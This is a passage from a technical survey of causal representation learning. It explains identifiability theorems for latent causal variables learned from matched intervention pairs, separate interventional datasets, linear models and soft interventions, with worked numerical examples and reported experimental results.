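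In this example there is a physical reason to prefer P1 and P2, because the particles are in different places and changing C alone would require a coordinated change to both at the same moment. But Spirtes points out that this argument rarely helps in psychology, biology or economics. Inflation and gross domestic product, for instance, are not in separate places. One drug might change a single type of cholesterol, while another changes the total without changing the difference between the types.

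*Green and grue causal variables* (Eberhardt, 2016) extends the result to linear structural equation models in general. The title alludes to the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" as green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. People who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need to mention a date to define "green", so "green" would seem as contrived to them as "grue" does to us. Spirtes's result suggests that there is likewise no "correct" set of causal variables, and Eberhardt examines whether preferring simpler systems or being able to intervene could help us choose one.

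Simplicity favours V1 and V2 over some alternatives. If we describe the two objects by the sum S = V1 + V2 and the difference T = V1 − V2, the equations become

S = 0.3 · S + 0.3 · T + U1 + 0.8 · U2
T = −0.3 · S − 0.3 · T + U1 − 0.8 · U2

Now each variable influences the other, and their noise terms are correlated. Spirtes obtained a similar graph from another system with one arrow, and knew of no algorithm that could reliably learn graphs with both feedback and correlated noise. But U1 and U2 give an even simpler description than V1 and V2, because they need no arrows. If we chose variables by simplicity alone, we would therefore select the spurious ICA solution.

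The remaining option is to use interventions, and von Kügelgen and colleagues take the causal variables to be those on which interventions are defined. This works only if something other than the model determines which actions count as interventions. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) examines a circular alternative, interpreting actions by the model's own notion of intervention. Every causal model that fits the observational distribution then also counts as valid for interventions.

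In the two-object example, a defender of the model without arrows could say that the perfect intervention on V2 was an action on both factors. No experiment could then count against the model. The paper proves that any interpretation with four seemingly desirable properties is circular, and defines five non-circular interpretations, which allow falsifiable predictions. Identifiability theorems avoid the problem by assuming that each dataset comes from an intervention on a single variable. For a real drug, researchers have to justify that assumption on other grounds.

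Data can sometimes show that a variable is badly chosen. Casini, Moneta and Capasso (2021), in *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, consider total cholesterol, the sum of two independent types, HDL and LDL. Suppose that HDL causes disease 1 and LDL causes disease 2. The diseases are independent overall but dependent among people with the same total cholesterol. A standard search algorithm would return a graph in which both diseases cause high cholesterol.

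Casini and colleagues propose a test that looks for the independent sources of variation behind the data. If the diseases caused total cholesterol, it would normally have noise of its own. Here it has none, because its only two sources are shared, one with disease 1 and the other with disease 2. Finding the sources is hard because there are four sources but only three recorded variables, and ordinary ICA needs at least as many variables as sources. They also exclude systems in which two recorded variables are blends of the same underlying variables, so their test does not apply to Spirtes's C and D.

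## Learning from pairs observed before and after an intervention

Interventions can at best determine latent variables up to renaming and rescaling. Pairs of observations of the same system, one before and one after something in it changes, are enough to reach this limit, even without labels identifying what changed.

### Pairs with independent factors

In the simplest case, the factors do not influence one another. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) studies pairs of images in which some factors keep their values and the rest take new random ones. For example, two video frames of a robot arm, taken close together, might differ in one joint angle and the background colour.

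Pairs help, for example, when exactly one of the independent normal factors U1 and U2 changes in each pair. If U1 goes from 0 to 1 while U2 stays at 0, the rotated factors W1 and W2 both go from 0 to 0.71. A model with factors W1 and W2 fits the individual images perfectly, but it assigns this pair probability zero because only one of its factors may change at a time.

In general, let k of the d factors change in each pair. Locatello and colleagues assume that the learner knows k, that the factors are continuous and have the same distribution, and that the decoder is smooth with a smooth inverse. Any model that reproduces the distribution of pairs then recovers the factors up to order and elementwise reparametrisation. The core of the proof is short:

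1. In any model that fits, d − k learned coordinates must be equal in the two images of a pair.
2. These coordinates can depend only on the factors that the two images share. If one of them depended on a factor with a new value, it would change too.
3. The set of shared factors varies from pair to pair. A coordinate that stays fixed when the images share factors 1 and 2, and also when they share factors 1 and 3, can depend only on factor 1.

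For the last step, the theorem requires each factor to have some chance of being the only one that stays the same in both of two randomly chosen pairs. If factors 1 and 2 always changed together, the learner could not detect a rotation of the two. The condition also excludes some cases where the factors could still be separated. With four factors and one change per pair, any two pairs leave at least two of the same factors unchanged, but three pairs that each change a different factor leave only one unchanged in all three.

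The practical method is a modified β-VAE that does not require k as an input. For each latent coordinate, it computes the KL divergence between the encoder's distributions for the two images. It treats the coordinate as shared if the divergence is below the midpoint between the largest and smallest divergences. With divergences of 0.1, 0.3 and 5, the midpoint is 2.55, so only the third coordinate counts as changed. The method then replaces the two distributions of each shared coordinate with an average, so that both images have the same encoding in that coordinate.

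Locatello and colleagues trained 6,000 models on pairs from five datasets and compared them with 9,000 unsupervised models of the six kinds described earlier. The models trained on pairs were consistently more disentangled. They were competitive even when the researchers used labels to pick the best unsupervised models but picked the pair-trained models by reconstruction error on the pairs. On the robot-arm images, the method worked better when fewer factors changed.

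*Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) considers a learner who does know which factors the images share. The paper splits disentanglement into two properties, consistency and restrictiveness. A learned coordinate is consistent with an object's size if fixing the coordinate fixes the size, even when the other coordinates change. It is restricted to size if changing the coordinate alone changes nothing except the size. Pairs that share only their size guarantee consistency, and pairs that differ only in size guarantee restrictiveness.

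The two-object example shows that neither property implies the other. If both images in a pair have the same V1, and each V2 is drawn separately from its distribution given V1, then a model with coordinates U1 and U2 fits these pairs just as well as one with V1 and V2. U1 is consistent with the first object's position, because U1 = V1. But changing U1 while U2 stays fixed moves both objects, so U1 is not restricted to the first. Adding pairs that share V2 excludes this model, since U2 generally differs between the two images of such a pair.

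Shu and colleagues prove that consistency for every factor gives full disentanglement, even when the factors are dependent. However, such pairs do not show which factor is the cause. Resampling V1 from its distribution given V2 is not an intervention, and for two normal variables this distribution is compatible with either causal direction.

Shu and colleagues trained 864 models on Shapes3D, each with supervision aimed at one of the two properties for one factor, and found that the properties were strongly correlated. The supervision does not guarantee this, so they attribute it to the models' own biases. They think the correlation led many researchers to believe that a single kind of supervision was enough.

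### Pairs from a causal model

Brehmer and colleagues extended the approach to latent variables that cause one another. In their model, a pair arises as follows:

1. Draw the noise terms and solve the causal equations. This gives the latent variables V and the first observation, x = f(V).
2. Choose a target at random, either one latent variable or none.
3. Give the target a new random value that does not depend on its causes or on its old value.
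4. Solve the other equations again with the same noise as before. This gives Ṽ and the second observation, x̃ = f(Ṽ).

The learner sees x and x̃ but not the intervention's target. In the two-object example, let U1 = 1 and U2 = 0.5, so that V1 and V2 both equal 1. An intervention that sets V1 to −1 also changes V2 to 0.6 · (−1) + 0.8 · 0.5 = −0.2. An intervention that sets V2 to 2 leaves V1 at 1.

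Since one intervention can move both objects, a method that looks for variables that change one at a time will find the noise encodings E1 and E2 rather than V1 and V2. Noise encodings are the noise values that the original causal equations would need to produce a given state. Moving V1 to −1 changes E1 from 1 to −1 and leaves E2 at 0.5. Moving V2 to 2 leaves E1 at 1 and changes E2 from 0.5 to (2 − 0.6)/0.8 = 1.75.

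The theorem of Brehmer and colleagues compares two latent causal models under these assumptions:

- The graph has no loops, the noise terms are independent, and the distribution is faithful to the graph.
- Both models have the same number of latent variables, and each variable and noise term is a real number.
- For fixed values of the causes, each causal equation is a smooth function of the noise with a smooth inverse. The decoder is also smooth and invertible, and it adds no noise.
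- Every intervention is perfect and targets at most one variable.
- Every variable is sometimes the target, and some pairs involve no intervention.

Under these assumptions, two models give the same distribution of pairs if and only if they are isomorphic in the sense of the row of stones, with a graph isomorphism π and a smooth change of scale for each variable and noise term. Write hᵢ for the causal equation of Vᵢ, φᵢ for the change of scale of Vᵢ and ηᵢ for that of its noise. Then

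φᵢ(hᵢ(causes, Uᵢ)) = h′_π(i)(rescaled causes, ηᵢ(Uᵢ))

Solving an equation and then rescaling the result gives the same value as rescaling the inputs and then solving the other model's equation. In the model with Z1 = 10 · V2 and Z2 = 2 · V1, multiplying V2 by 10 gives 6 · V1 + 8 · U2. Doubling V1 to get Z2 and then using the equation Z1 = 3 · Z2 + 8 · U2 gives the same result. The equations that apply after an intervention must match in this way too.

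### Why the pairs identify the model

For two objects, a pair of latent states consists of four numbers, the values of V1 and V2 before and after the intervention. Because the noise stays fixed, only some combinations of these numbers are possible for each intervention target.

| Target | Stays the same | Dimensions of the surface |
|---|---|---|
| None | V1 and V2 | 2 |
| V1 | V2 − 0.6 · V1 | 3 |
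| V2 | V1 | 3 |

With n latent variables, the n noise terms and the target's new value determine the pair, so the possible pairs for each target form a surface of n + 1 dimensions in a space of 2n. The two three-dimensional surfaces in the table meet only where neither object has moved. An intervention produces such a pair with probability zero, so almost every pair lies on exactly one target's surface.

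Suppose a second model, with decoder f′, fits the same data. The map φ = f′⁻¹∘f takes latent states of the first model to latent states of the second. When φ is applied to both halves of every pair, it must map each surface of the first model onto a surface of the second. Each target in one model therefore corresponds to a target in the other.

This does not yet rule out mixing, because the noise encodings also have one surface per target. E2 stays the same when V1 is the target, and E1 stays the same when V2 is the target. The proof uses the assumption that interventions are perfect to exclude these encodings.

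Let Z = φ_Z(V1, V2) be the learned variable whose interventions correspond to those on V2. An intervention on V2 replaces it with Ṽ2 and leaves V1 unchanged, so the new value of Z is φ_Z(V1, Ṽ2). In the second model this is a perfect intervention on Z, so the new value must have the same distribution whatever V1 was. For every value of V1, φ_Z therefore maps the fixed distribution of Ṽ2 to that same distribution.

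On the real line, only two smooth functions can do this. One maps each percentile of Ṽ2 to the same percentile of Z, and the other reverses the percentiles. φ_Z cannot jump between them as V1 varies smoothly, so it is the same for every V1, and Z depends on V2 alone. A similar argument shows that the other learned variable depends only on V1.

The noise encoding E2 fails this test because, as in the spurious ICA solution, a perfect intervention on V2 makes it depend on V1.

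The last step is to match the graphs. Assuming faithfulness, an intervention on a variable changes all its descendants and no other variables, so corresponding variables must have corresponding ancestors. The causal equations then determine which ancestors are direct causes. Without faithfulness, an intervention can leave a descendant unchanged. In the earlier example with V3 = 0.5 · V2 − 0.3 · V1 + U3, changing V1 does not change V3, even though V1 is a direct cause of V3.

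### Soft interventions, angles and vectors

Brehmer and colleagues also give counterexamples that show why some of the assumptions matter. With soft interventions, the theorem fails. Suppose that intervening on V2 only lowers its coefficient from 0.6 to 0.3, and replace V2 with the sum S = V1 + V2. The equation for S is

S = 1.6 · V1 + 0.8 · U2

before the intervention and

S = 1.3 · V1 + 0.8 · Ũ2

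after it, where Ũ2 is new noise. The model with V1 and S produces the same pairs and has the same graph, but S mixes the two positions.

V1 is still recoverable here because it stays the same whenever V2 is the target. Von Kügelgen and colleagues cite a more general result that, with pairs from imperfect interventions, one can identify the variables that stay the same because they are not descendants of the target.

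The theorem also fails if the latent variables are angles, such as hues on a colour wheel. Let V2 = V1 + U2, where angles wrap around after a full turn, and let every intervention choose a new angle uniformly at random. A model that uses V2 − V1 in place of V2 has no arrow but produces the same pairs. Any rotation leaves a uniform distribution on a circle unchanged, so the learner cannot detect a rotation that depends on V1. Variables that are vectors, such as an object's position in a plane, cause the same problem, because infinitely many smooth maps preserve a distribution in two or more dimensions.

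### Explicit and implicit models

The theorem gives a reason to fit a latent causal model to the pairs by maximum likelihood. Brehmer and colleagues first tried this with an explicit latent causal model, a VAE whose latent coordinates are the causal variables and whose prior contains a graph and a set of causal equations.

Training recovered the graph when the true variables were supplied, but it could not reliably recover the graph and the variables together. A common failure was a model with partly disentangled variables and the right adjacencies, but some reversed arrows. Such a graph is often Markov equivalent to the true one, so it can fit the distribution of the pre-intervention observations perfectly. Training gets stuck there because reversing an arrow is a discrete step, and gradually changing the variables makes the fit worse before it gets better.

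Training a separate model for each possible graph and keeping the one with the lowest loss worked better. The median run found the right graph on four of six datasets with three latent variables. On the other two, its DCI disentanglement scores were only 0.45 and 0.43. The search is also impractical for larger systems, because the number of possible graph shapes grows from six with three latent variables to more than a trillion with ten.

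An implicit latent causal model contains no graph while it learns the variables. Its latent coordinates are the noise encodings. Only the target's encoding changes between the two observations in a pair, so the model infers the target from how much each encoding changes. It then learns a function that uses the other encodings to transform the target's new encoding into a standard normal value independent of those other encodings.

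In the example, let Ṽ2 be a standard normal. The new encoding Ẽ2 depends on E1, but the combination

0.6 · E1 + 0.8 · Ẽ2 = Ṽ2

removes the dependence, and its coefficients are those of the causal equation for V2. The arrow from V1 to V2 appears as this function's dependence on E1, which can grow or shrink gradually during training. Afterwards, a causal discovery algorithm called ENCO can extract the graph, using the learned variables and the inferred targets. Brehmer and colleagues also wrote a faster heuristic that tests which learned functions depend on which coordinates.

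### Results

Brehmer and colleagues tested the implicit model on three kinds of data. The first was a toy dataset much like the two-object example, with an extra term of 0.3 · V1² in the equation for V2. The second, Causal3DIdent, contains rendered images of an object under a coloured spotlight, in six versions that cover every graph shape for three variables. In the third, CausalCircuit, a simulated robot arm presses buttons that control three lights, some of which affect others.

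The table gives DCI disentanglement scores, which have their own weaknesses. The "independent pairs" model also learns from pairs but assumes that the factors are independent. The β-VAE does not use the pairing, and slot attention divides each image into objects.

| Dataset | Implicit model | Independent pairs | β-VAE | Slot attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy data | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.52 | not tested |
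| Causal3DIdent | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| CausalCircuit | 0.97 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

With ENCO, the implicit model found the correct graph every time. The heuristic made one error, on one version of Causal3DIdent. The independent-pairs model averaged 1, 1.67 and 5 wrong arrows on the three kinds of data, which equals the average number of arrows in the true graphs. We would expect this if the model had recovered something like the noise terms and found no arrows between them. That would also explain why it identified the intervention targets as accurately as the implicit model did, in 96% to 100% of cases.

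The researchers tested the method under favourable conditions. For each dataset, they reported the median of three training runs, and they compressed the CausalCircuit images to 16 numbers before training the implicit model. They also tested larger systems, using linear causal equations and a decoder that only rotated the variables. Recovery was reliable up to about ten variables and worsened beyond that. When the lights in CausalCircuit could only be on or off, which violates the assumption of real-valued variables, the model had difficulty separating them.

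### How realistic the pairs are

The survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) identifies perfect interventions and counterfactual pairs as two main assumptions behind the theorem. A counterfactual pair shows a system as it is and as it would have been, with the same noise, if one variable had been different. A simulator can produce such pairs by reusing its random numbers. In the mouse example, a researcher would need the weight of the same offspring with and without the genetic edit.

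Frames from a video of someone handling objects could approximate these pairs, but other things change between frames. If V1 moves from 1 to −1 while U2 drifts from 0.5 to 0.6, for example, V2 ends at −0.12 instead of −0.2, and the pair lies on none of the surfaces in the proof. A small drift might do little harm in practice, but the theorem does not cover it, and Brehmer and colleagues say the approximation's usefulness is still untested.

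Pairs also contain information that separate samples lack. Suppose an alternative equation for V2 has the noise term +0.8 · U2 when V1 is positive and −0.8 · U2 when V1 is negative. Since U2 is symmetric around zero, both equations give V2 the same distribution given V1, and no experiment with fresh samples could distinguish them. But if V1 moves from 1 to −1 while U2 stays at 0.5, V2 ends at −0.2 under the original equation and at −1 under the alternative.

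The theorem's smoothness assumption excludes the alternative, which jumps at V1 = 0. More generally, the assumption implies that a second object at the 90th percentile for its old V1 will be at the 90th percentile for its new V1, which is not true of every real system.

Brehmer and colleagues consider perfect interventions "arguably the biggest mismatch" with real systems. They also note that every latent variable must affect the observations directly, so hidden common causes that have no direct effect on them remain an unsolved problem. They call the whole setting "far from practical" at present.

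### When some variables are never targeted

In many systems, some variables cannot be changed at all, or can be changed only together with others. How much of the causal model the learner can still identify depends on which variables these are.

Suppose interventions in the two-object example target only V2. V1 then has the same value before and after every intervention, which identifies it, and the percentile argument still identifies V2. Since moving V2 does not affect V1 but the two are correlated, the arrow must run from V1 to V2, so the learner recovers the whole model.

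If interventions target only V1, the spurious ICA solution fits every pair, so the learner can recover the first object's position but cannot tell whether that position influences the second object's.

*On the Identifiability of Causal Abstractions* (Li, Kaba and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) studies the general case, in which interventions can target arbitrary subsets of the latent variables. It provides a framework for calculating how much of the causal model a given set of possible interventions identifies. The result is a causal abstraction, which describes the same system in less detail.

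A small case shows why a coarser model may be the best available. Add a third variable to the example, V3 = 0.5 · V2 + U3, so that the graph is the chain V1 → V2 → V3. Suppose that one kind of intervention gives V1 and V2 new independent standard normal values together, and another targets V3 alone. Now replace V1 and V2 with

M1 = (V1 − V2)/√2
M2 = (V1 + V2)/√2

M1 and M2 are independent before an intervention, and after a joint intervention they are again independent standard normals. The third equation becomes V3 = 0.35 · M2 − 0.35 · M1 + U3, so the graph is the collider M1 → V3 ← M2. Both models produce the same pairs, so the learner cannot tell the chain from the collider. In both models, however, the first two variables jointly influence V3. The coarser model therefore has two nodes, with an arrow from a two-dimensional variable containing V1 and V2 to V3.

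A learner could arrive at this description without knowing the number of latent variables. Because the decoder is invertible, the individual observations form a three-dimensional surface. Pairs from an intervention on V3 form a four-dimensional surface, and pairs from a joint intervention form a five-dimensional one. The learner could therefore infer that there are three latent dimensions and that one kind of intervention always sets two of them at once.

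## Learning from separate datasets under different interventions

Most experiments do not produce matched pairs. A biologist who adds a drug to one dish of cells and leaves another dish alone gets two sets of measurements, but no cell appears in both. The learner then has separate datasets, called environments, and can compare only their distributions.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues study a setting where all the datasets share the decoder f. Each intervention targets one latent variable, but which one is unknown.

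For the two objects, consider three datasets:

- Dataset 0 has no intervention.
- In dataset 1, V1 = 2 + U1.
- In dataset 2, V2 = 2 + U2, which is a perfect intervention.

### Dividing one density by another

The density of an image x = f(v) includes a factor for how much the decoder stretches volume. As in the iVAE proof, this factor disappears when we divide the density of x in dataset 1 by its density in dataset 0. The equation for V2 is also the same in both, so its density p2(v2 | v1) cancels as well:

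p(x | dataset 1) / p(x | dataset 0) = p̃1(v1) / p1(v1) = exp(2 · v1 − 2)

Here p1 is the usual density of V1 and p̃1 is its density under the intervention. Images with V1 = 1 are equally common in the two datasets, and images with V1 = 2 are about 7.4 times as common in dataset 1. The learner can estimate this ratio without knowing the decoder, so it can sort the images by the position of the first object.

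The iVAE proof assumes independent factors, whereas von Kügelgen and colleagues allow V1 to cause V2. Suppose that a second model with latent variables Z1 and Z2 fits all three datasets, and write v1 = ψ1(z1, z2) and v2 = ψ2(z1, z2). Suppose also that this model treats dataset 1 as an intervention on Z1 and dataset 2 as one on Z2. The proof then has four steps:

1. Both models must give the same ratio, so q̃1(z1) / q1(z1) = r(ψ1(z1, z2)), where r = p̃1/p1 and q stands for the densities of the second model.
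2. The left side does not contain z2. Differentiating with respect to z2 gives 0 = r′(v1) · ∂ψ1/∂z2. The theorem assumes that r′ is never zero, so ∂ψ1/∂z2 = 0 and V1 depends on Z1 alone.
3. In dataset 2, both models have a perfect intervention on their second variable. For every value of z1, the function ψ2 must therefore map the same distribution of Z2 to the same distribution of V2. By the percentile argument used for matched pairs, ψ2 cannot depend on z1.
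4. Each learned variable now corresponds to one true variable. V1 and V2 are dependent in dataset 0, so Z1 and Z2 are too, and the learned graph must contain the arrow.

The third step fails for soft interventions, because the distribution of the second variable would still depend on the first.

### When a model assigns the datasets to the wrong variables

The second model might instead treat dataset 1 as an intervention on Z2 and dataset 2 as one on Z1. Comparing dataset 2 with dataset 0 then gives

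q̃1(z1) / q1(z1) = p̃2(v2) / p2(v2 | v1)

The right side depends on both true variables, so this equation does not force any derivative to be zero, and Z1 could be a mixture of V1 and V2.

However, Z1 would have to meet a further condition. In this model dataset 1 comes from an intervention on Z2, which cannot affect Z1. The ratio on the right is a function of Z1, so it must have the same distribution in datasets 0 and 1. Von Kügelgen and colleagues exclude this possibility with a genericity condition. It requires some continuous function φ for which the average of

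φ( p̃2(V2) / p2(V2 | V1) )

differs between dataset 0 and the dataset with an intervention on V1. In the two-object example we can take φ to be the logarithm. The average is −2.22 in dataset 0 and −0.54 in dataset 1, so the condition holds and the wrong assignment cannot fit.

A small constructed case shows what can happen otherwise. Let x and y be two recorded quantities between −1 and 1, and let f(t) = 3t² − 1. Suppose the three datasets have these densities:

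- no intervention: ¼ · (1 + ¼ · f(x) · f(y))
- intervention A: the same density multiplied by 1 + y/2
- intervention B: the same density multiplied by 1 + x/2

In one model, y is the cause. Intervention A changes the distribution of y but not the distribution of x given y. Intervention B leaves y uniform. The effect is the percentile of x among cases in dataset B with the same y. This percentile is independent of y in dataset B by the Darmois construction, so B is a perfect intervention on the effect.

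But the densities stay the same if we swap x with y and A with B. A second model, in which x is the cause and B is the intervention on it, therefore fits all three datasets equally well, and the data don't determine which quantity is the cause.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues argue that such cases require fine-tuning between the original and the intervened mechanisms, and that mechanisms chosen at random should satisfy the condition. This example is fine-tuned because intervention A changes y without changing the overall distribution of x, even though x and y are dependent. When a case is only close to fine-tuned, the true model could still be hard to identify in practice. If the factor for intervention A were 1 + y/2 + f(y)/20, the second model would no longer fit exactly, but a learner with perfect knowledge of both models would still need about 75,000 observations from dataset A to favour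 the true one by 20 to 1.

### Two interventions on each variable

With more than two variables, there are more ways to assign the datasets wrongly (n! − 1 for n variables). Von Kügelgen and colleagues conjecture that one perfect intervention per variable is still enough under suitable genericity conditions. Their theorem avoids the problem by using two different perfect interventions on each variable. The learner must know which datasets share a target, but doesn't need to know what the target is. A learner might know this if a researcher ran the same experimental procedure with two different settings.

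For example, suppose a fourth dataset has V2 = U2. Dividing the density of dataset 2 by that of the fourth dataset gives exp(2 · v2 − 2). Both interventions cut V2 off from its cause, so V1 no longer appears in the ratio. Each pair of datasets therefore isolates one variable, regardless of its position in the graph. The same differentiation as before shows that this variable depends on only one learned coordinate.

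The graph follows from faithfulness. If V1 causes V2 but the learned graph has no arrow between the corresponding variables, that graph implies a conditional independence in the dataset with an intervention on V1. The true variables would have to satisfy it too, which would violate faithfulness. The theorem doesn't require observational data, but it assumes that the learner knows the number of latent variables.

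The two interventions on a variable must also differ enough that the ratio of their densities rises or falls everywhere. If the ratios for two variables were flat over some region, a measure-preserving map such as the earlier swirl could mix the variables inside that region without changing any dataset.

### An experiment with two latent variables

Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested the two-variable theorem on 50 simulated processes. In each, V1 caused V2 through a linear equation with Gaussian noise, and the decoder was a random neural network with two outputs. A perfect intervention on each variable moved its mean to 2 or −2. Each of the three datasets contained 200,000 observations.

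For each process, the researchers trained four kinds of normalizing flow. Two included an arrow between the latent variables and two did not, and within each pair one assigned the interventions correctly and the other swapped them. In most cases, the fully correct model had the highest likelihood on held-out data. It was also the only one that recovered the latent variables well, with a correlation close to 1 between each learned variable and its true counterpart.

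The conditions favoured the method because the flows assumed the right kind of latent model and the causal coefficients were large, with absolute values between 2 and 10. The processes don't quite meet the theorem's conditions. If the coefficient is α and the intervention moves the mean of V2 to m, the derivative of the log ratio with respect to v2 is m − α · v1, which is zero where v1 = m/α. This probably makes little difference, since such points have probability zero.

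A second experiment used 20 nonlinear processes, each with three variables and one intervention per variable, fewer than the general theorem requires. The researchers fixed the causal order in advance. A correct assignment of the interventions still had the highest likelihood in most cases, but by a smaller margin. Trying every graph and every assignment quickly becomes impractical as the number of variables grows.

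### Comparing gradients of the log density

Another way to learn is based on the derivatives in these proofs. The score of a distribution is the gradient of its log density. Subtracting the scores of two datasets gives the gradient of their log density ratio, in which the unchanged mechanisms again cancel. Varici, Acartürk and colleagues developed this approach for linear decoders in *Score-based Causal Representation Learning with Interventions* (2023).

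An intervention on a variable changes the score only in the coordinates of that variable and its direct causes. If two datasets come from different perfect interventions on the same variable, their scores differ only in that variable's coordinate. Mixing the variables spreads this difference over more coordinates, as the table illustrates with S = V1 + V2 and T = V1 − V2.

| Datasets compared | Difference for (V1, V2) | Difference for (S, T) |
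|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1 and dataset 0 | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Dataset 2 and dataset 0 | both entries vary | both entries vary |
| V2 = 2 + U2 and V2 = U2 | (0, 2) | (1, −1) |

The learner can estimate the difference between the scores of the images once and convert it for any candidate encoder h:

score difference for z = Jᵀ · (score difference for x)

where J is the Jacobian of the decoder that inverts h. Learning then amounts to finding the encoder whose score differences have the fewest non-zero entries.

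*General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning* (Varıcı, Acartürk and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to any smooth invertible decoder. The extended method recovers the graph and the variables, up to graph isomorphism and elementwise reparametrisation, from two perfect interventions on each variable and a dataset without interventions.

When we compare an intervention on a variable with dataset 0, the other coordinates of the score that change correspond to the variable's direct causes. The second row of the table therefore shows that V1 causes V2. This test does not rely on faithfulness. In the earlier example with V3 = 0.5 · V2 − 0.3 · V1 + U3, V1 and V3 are independent because two effects cancel. But a perfect intervention on V3 changes the V1 coordinate of the score by 0.3 · U3, which reveals the direct arrow from V1 to V3.

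The learner also does not need to know which datasets share a target. Suppose there are two groups of n datasets, each with one intervention on every variable, in an unknown order. The method tries every way of matching the two groups and checks three conditions:

- The scores of two matched datasets differ in only one coordinate, and this coordinate is a different one for each match.
- Compared with dataset 0, two matched datasets change the same coordinates.
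- No two learned variables are direct causes of each other.

Varıcı and colleagues proved that no encoder can satisfy all three conditions if the matching is wrong. Searching for the right matching takes a lot of computation, since eight variables already allow 40,320 matchings. The experiments used only datasets with known matches.

Those experiments also showed that the method depends heavily on accurate score estimates. With exact score differences, the learned graph had at most 0.12 wrong arrows on average for five variables and about 1.5 for eight. With estimated scores, it had between 4.4 and 5.1 wrong arrows on average for five variables. The true graphs had five arrows on average, so a graph with no arrows would have been about as accurate.

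### What a linear model adds

Restricting the decoder or the causal equations can reduce the number of interventions needed for identification. Squires and colleagues proved that if the decoder and the causal equations are both linear, one perfect intervention on each latent variable, together with a dataset without interventions, is enough. Their method compares precision matrices, the inverses of covariance matrices.

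Suppose that interventions replace V1 with 2 · U1 in one dataset and V2 with 2 · U2 in another. Subtracting the precision matrix of dataset 0 from those of the new datasets gives

- intervention on V1: (−0.75, 0; 0, 0)
- intervention on V2: (−0.56, 0.94; 0.94, −1.31)

where a semicolon separates the rows. The first matrix has rank 1 and the second has rank 2. A linear decoder does not change these ranks, so the learner can see from the images that the first intervention targeted a variable without causes. The single direction in the first matrix then identifies V1. The second matrix shows only that its target is some combination of V1 and V2. But V2 is the only such combination that is uncorrelated with V1 after a perfect intervention, so the learner can identify it too.

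Only the decoder or the causal equations need to be linear, not both. If the decoder is linear, the score-based work showed that one perfect intervention per variable suffices for general causal equations. If the causal equations are linear with Gaussian noise, the decoder can be any smooth invertible function. Von Kügelgen and colleagues attribute the second result to a 2023 paper by Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues. That result excludes interventions that only shift a variable's mean, so it covers V1 = 2 · U1 but not V1 = 2 + U1.

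These assumptions also partly determine the latent variables' units. Replacing V2 with sinh(V2) would make it non-Gaussian, so the linear Gaussian model allows only linear changes of scale. But the learner assumes this restriction by choosing the model, and the guarantee does not apply if the latent variables are not Gaussian on any scale.

### Soft interventions

Many real interventions are soft. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of RNA interference in genetics, which changes how a gene behaves without cutting it off from its causes.

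Even in a fully linear model, one soft intervention on each variable leaves much undetermined. Consider the chain V1 → V2 → V3, with V3 = 0.5 · V2 + U3, and replace V2 with S = V1 + V2. The equations become

S = 1.6 · V1 + 0.8 · U2
V3 = 0.5 · S − 0.5 · V1 + U3

This model has an extra arrow from V1 to V3. As with matched pairs, a soft intervention on V2 becomes a soft intervention on S. If a soft intervention on V3 lowers the effect of V2 from 0.5 to 0.2, the last equation becomes V3 = 0.2 · S − 0.2 · V1 + U3. Each intervention still changes one equation, so the learner cannot tell the chain from the graph with three arrows.

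Squires and colleagues showed that soft interventions of this kind determine a linear model's graph only up to transitive closure. The transitive closure of a graph has an arrow from each variable to everything it affects, directly or indirectly. The learner can find out that V1 affects V3, but not whether it does so directly. Each learned variable may also be a mixture of a true variable and its ancestors.

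Varici and colleagues' 2023 paper shows that with a linear decoder and sufficiently nonlinear causal equations, one soft intervention per variable determines the whole graph. Two-layer neural networks with a full-rank first layer are nonlinear enough. The nonlinearity also reduces the ways in which the variables can be mixed, though some mixing may remain.

### The surrounded-node ambiguity

In *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2023) specify precisely which mixtures remain. They begin with a linear decoder and linear causal equations, but allow every equation to change in every dataset, as long as no arrow appears or disappears. The noise terms must have different distributions, and at most one can be Gaussian.

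The datasets must also vary enough. For example, if a variable has two direct causes, the pairs of coefficients in the different datasets must not all lie on a line. This rules out the extra arrow in the last example, where the coefficients of S and V1 were (0.5, −0.5) in one dataset and (0.2, −0.2) in another. Under these conditions, n datasets are enough to recover the graph of n variables. If each soft intervention targeted only one variable, the number of datasets needed would grow with n² in the worst case.

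The method applies linear ICA to each dataset, which recovers the noise terms as combinations of the observations. For the chain, the results are proportional to

- V1,
- V2 − a · V1, and
- V3 − b · V2,

where the coefficients a and b change from dataset to dataset. Over all the datasets, the second expression spans every combination of V1 and V2, and the third spans every combination of V2 and V3. The only variable in both sets is V2, so the learner can isolate it. Nothing isolates V3 from V2 in the same way.

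In general, a variable may stay mixed with a direct cause that also directly causes all of the variable's effects. Such a cause surrounds the variable. Mixing V2 with V1 in the chain would make V3 depend directly on V1, which would show up as an extra arrow. Mixing V3 with V2 does not affect any other equation, because V3 has no effects. In the collider V1 → V3 ← V2, the learner can recover both causes, but V3 may be mixed with either or both.

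Jin and Syrgkanis proved that this surrounded-node ambiguity is unavoidable in their setting. They proved the same for general decoders and causal equations when the learner has several soft interventions on each variable and knows which datasets share a target. Any graph with at least one arrow contains a variable that has a cause but no effects, and that variable's direct causes all surround it. Soft interventions therefore leave at least one variable mixed in any such graph.

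A perfect or nearly perfect intervention is more informative only if the learner knows that it is one. Suppose a soft intervention reduces the effect of V1 on V2 from 0.6 to 0.001. In the model with S = V1 + V2, the coefficient falls from 1.6 to 1.001, which is also a valid soft intervention. A learner who knew that the intervention removed nearly all of the dependence could reject that model, but a theorem about arbitrary soft interventions does not assume this knowledge.

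In simulations with five, eight or ten variables, Jin and Syrgkanis's method recovered about 80% of the graphs exactly. In an example they examined closely, it accurately estimated the variables without surrounding causes and left the others mixed, as the theory predicts.

### General datasets with a nonlinear decoder

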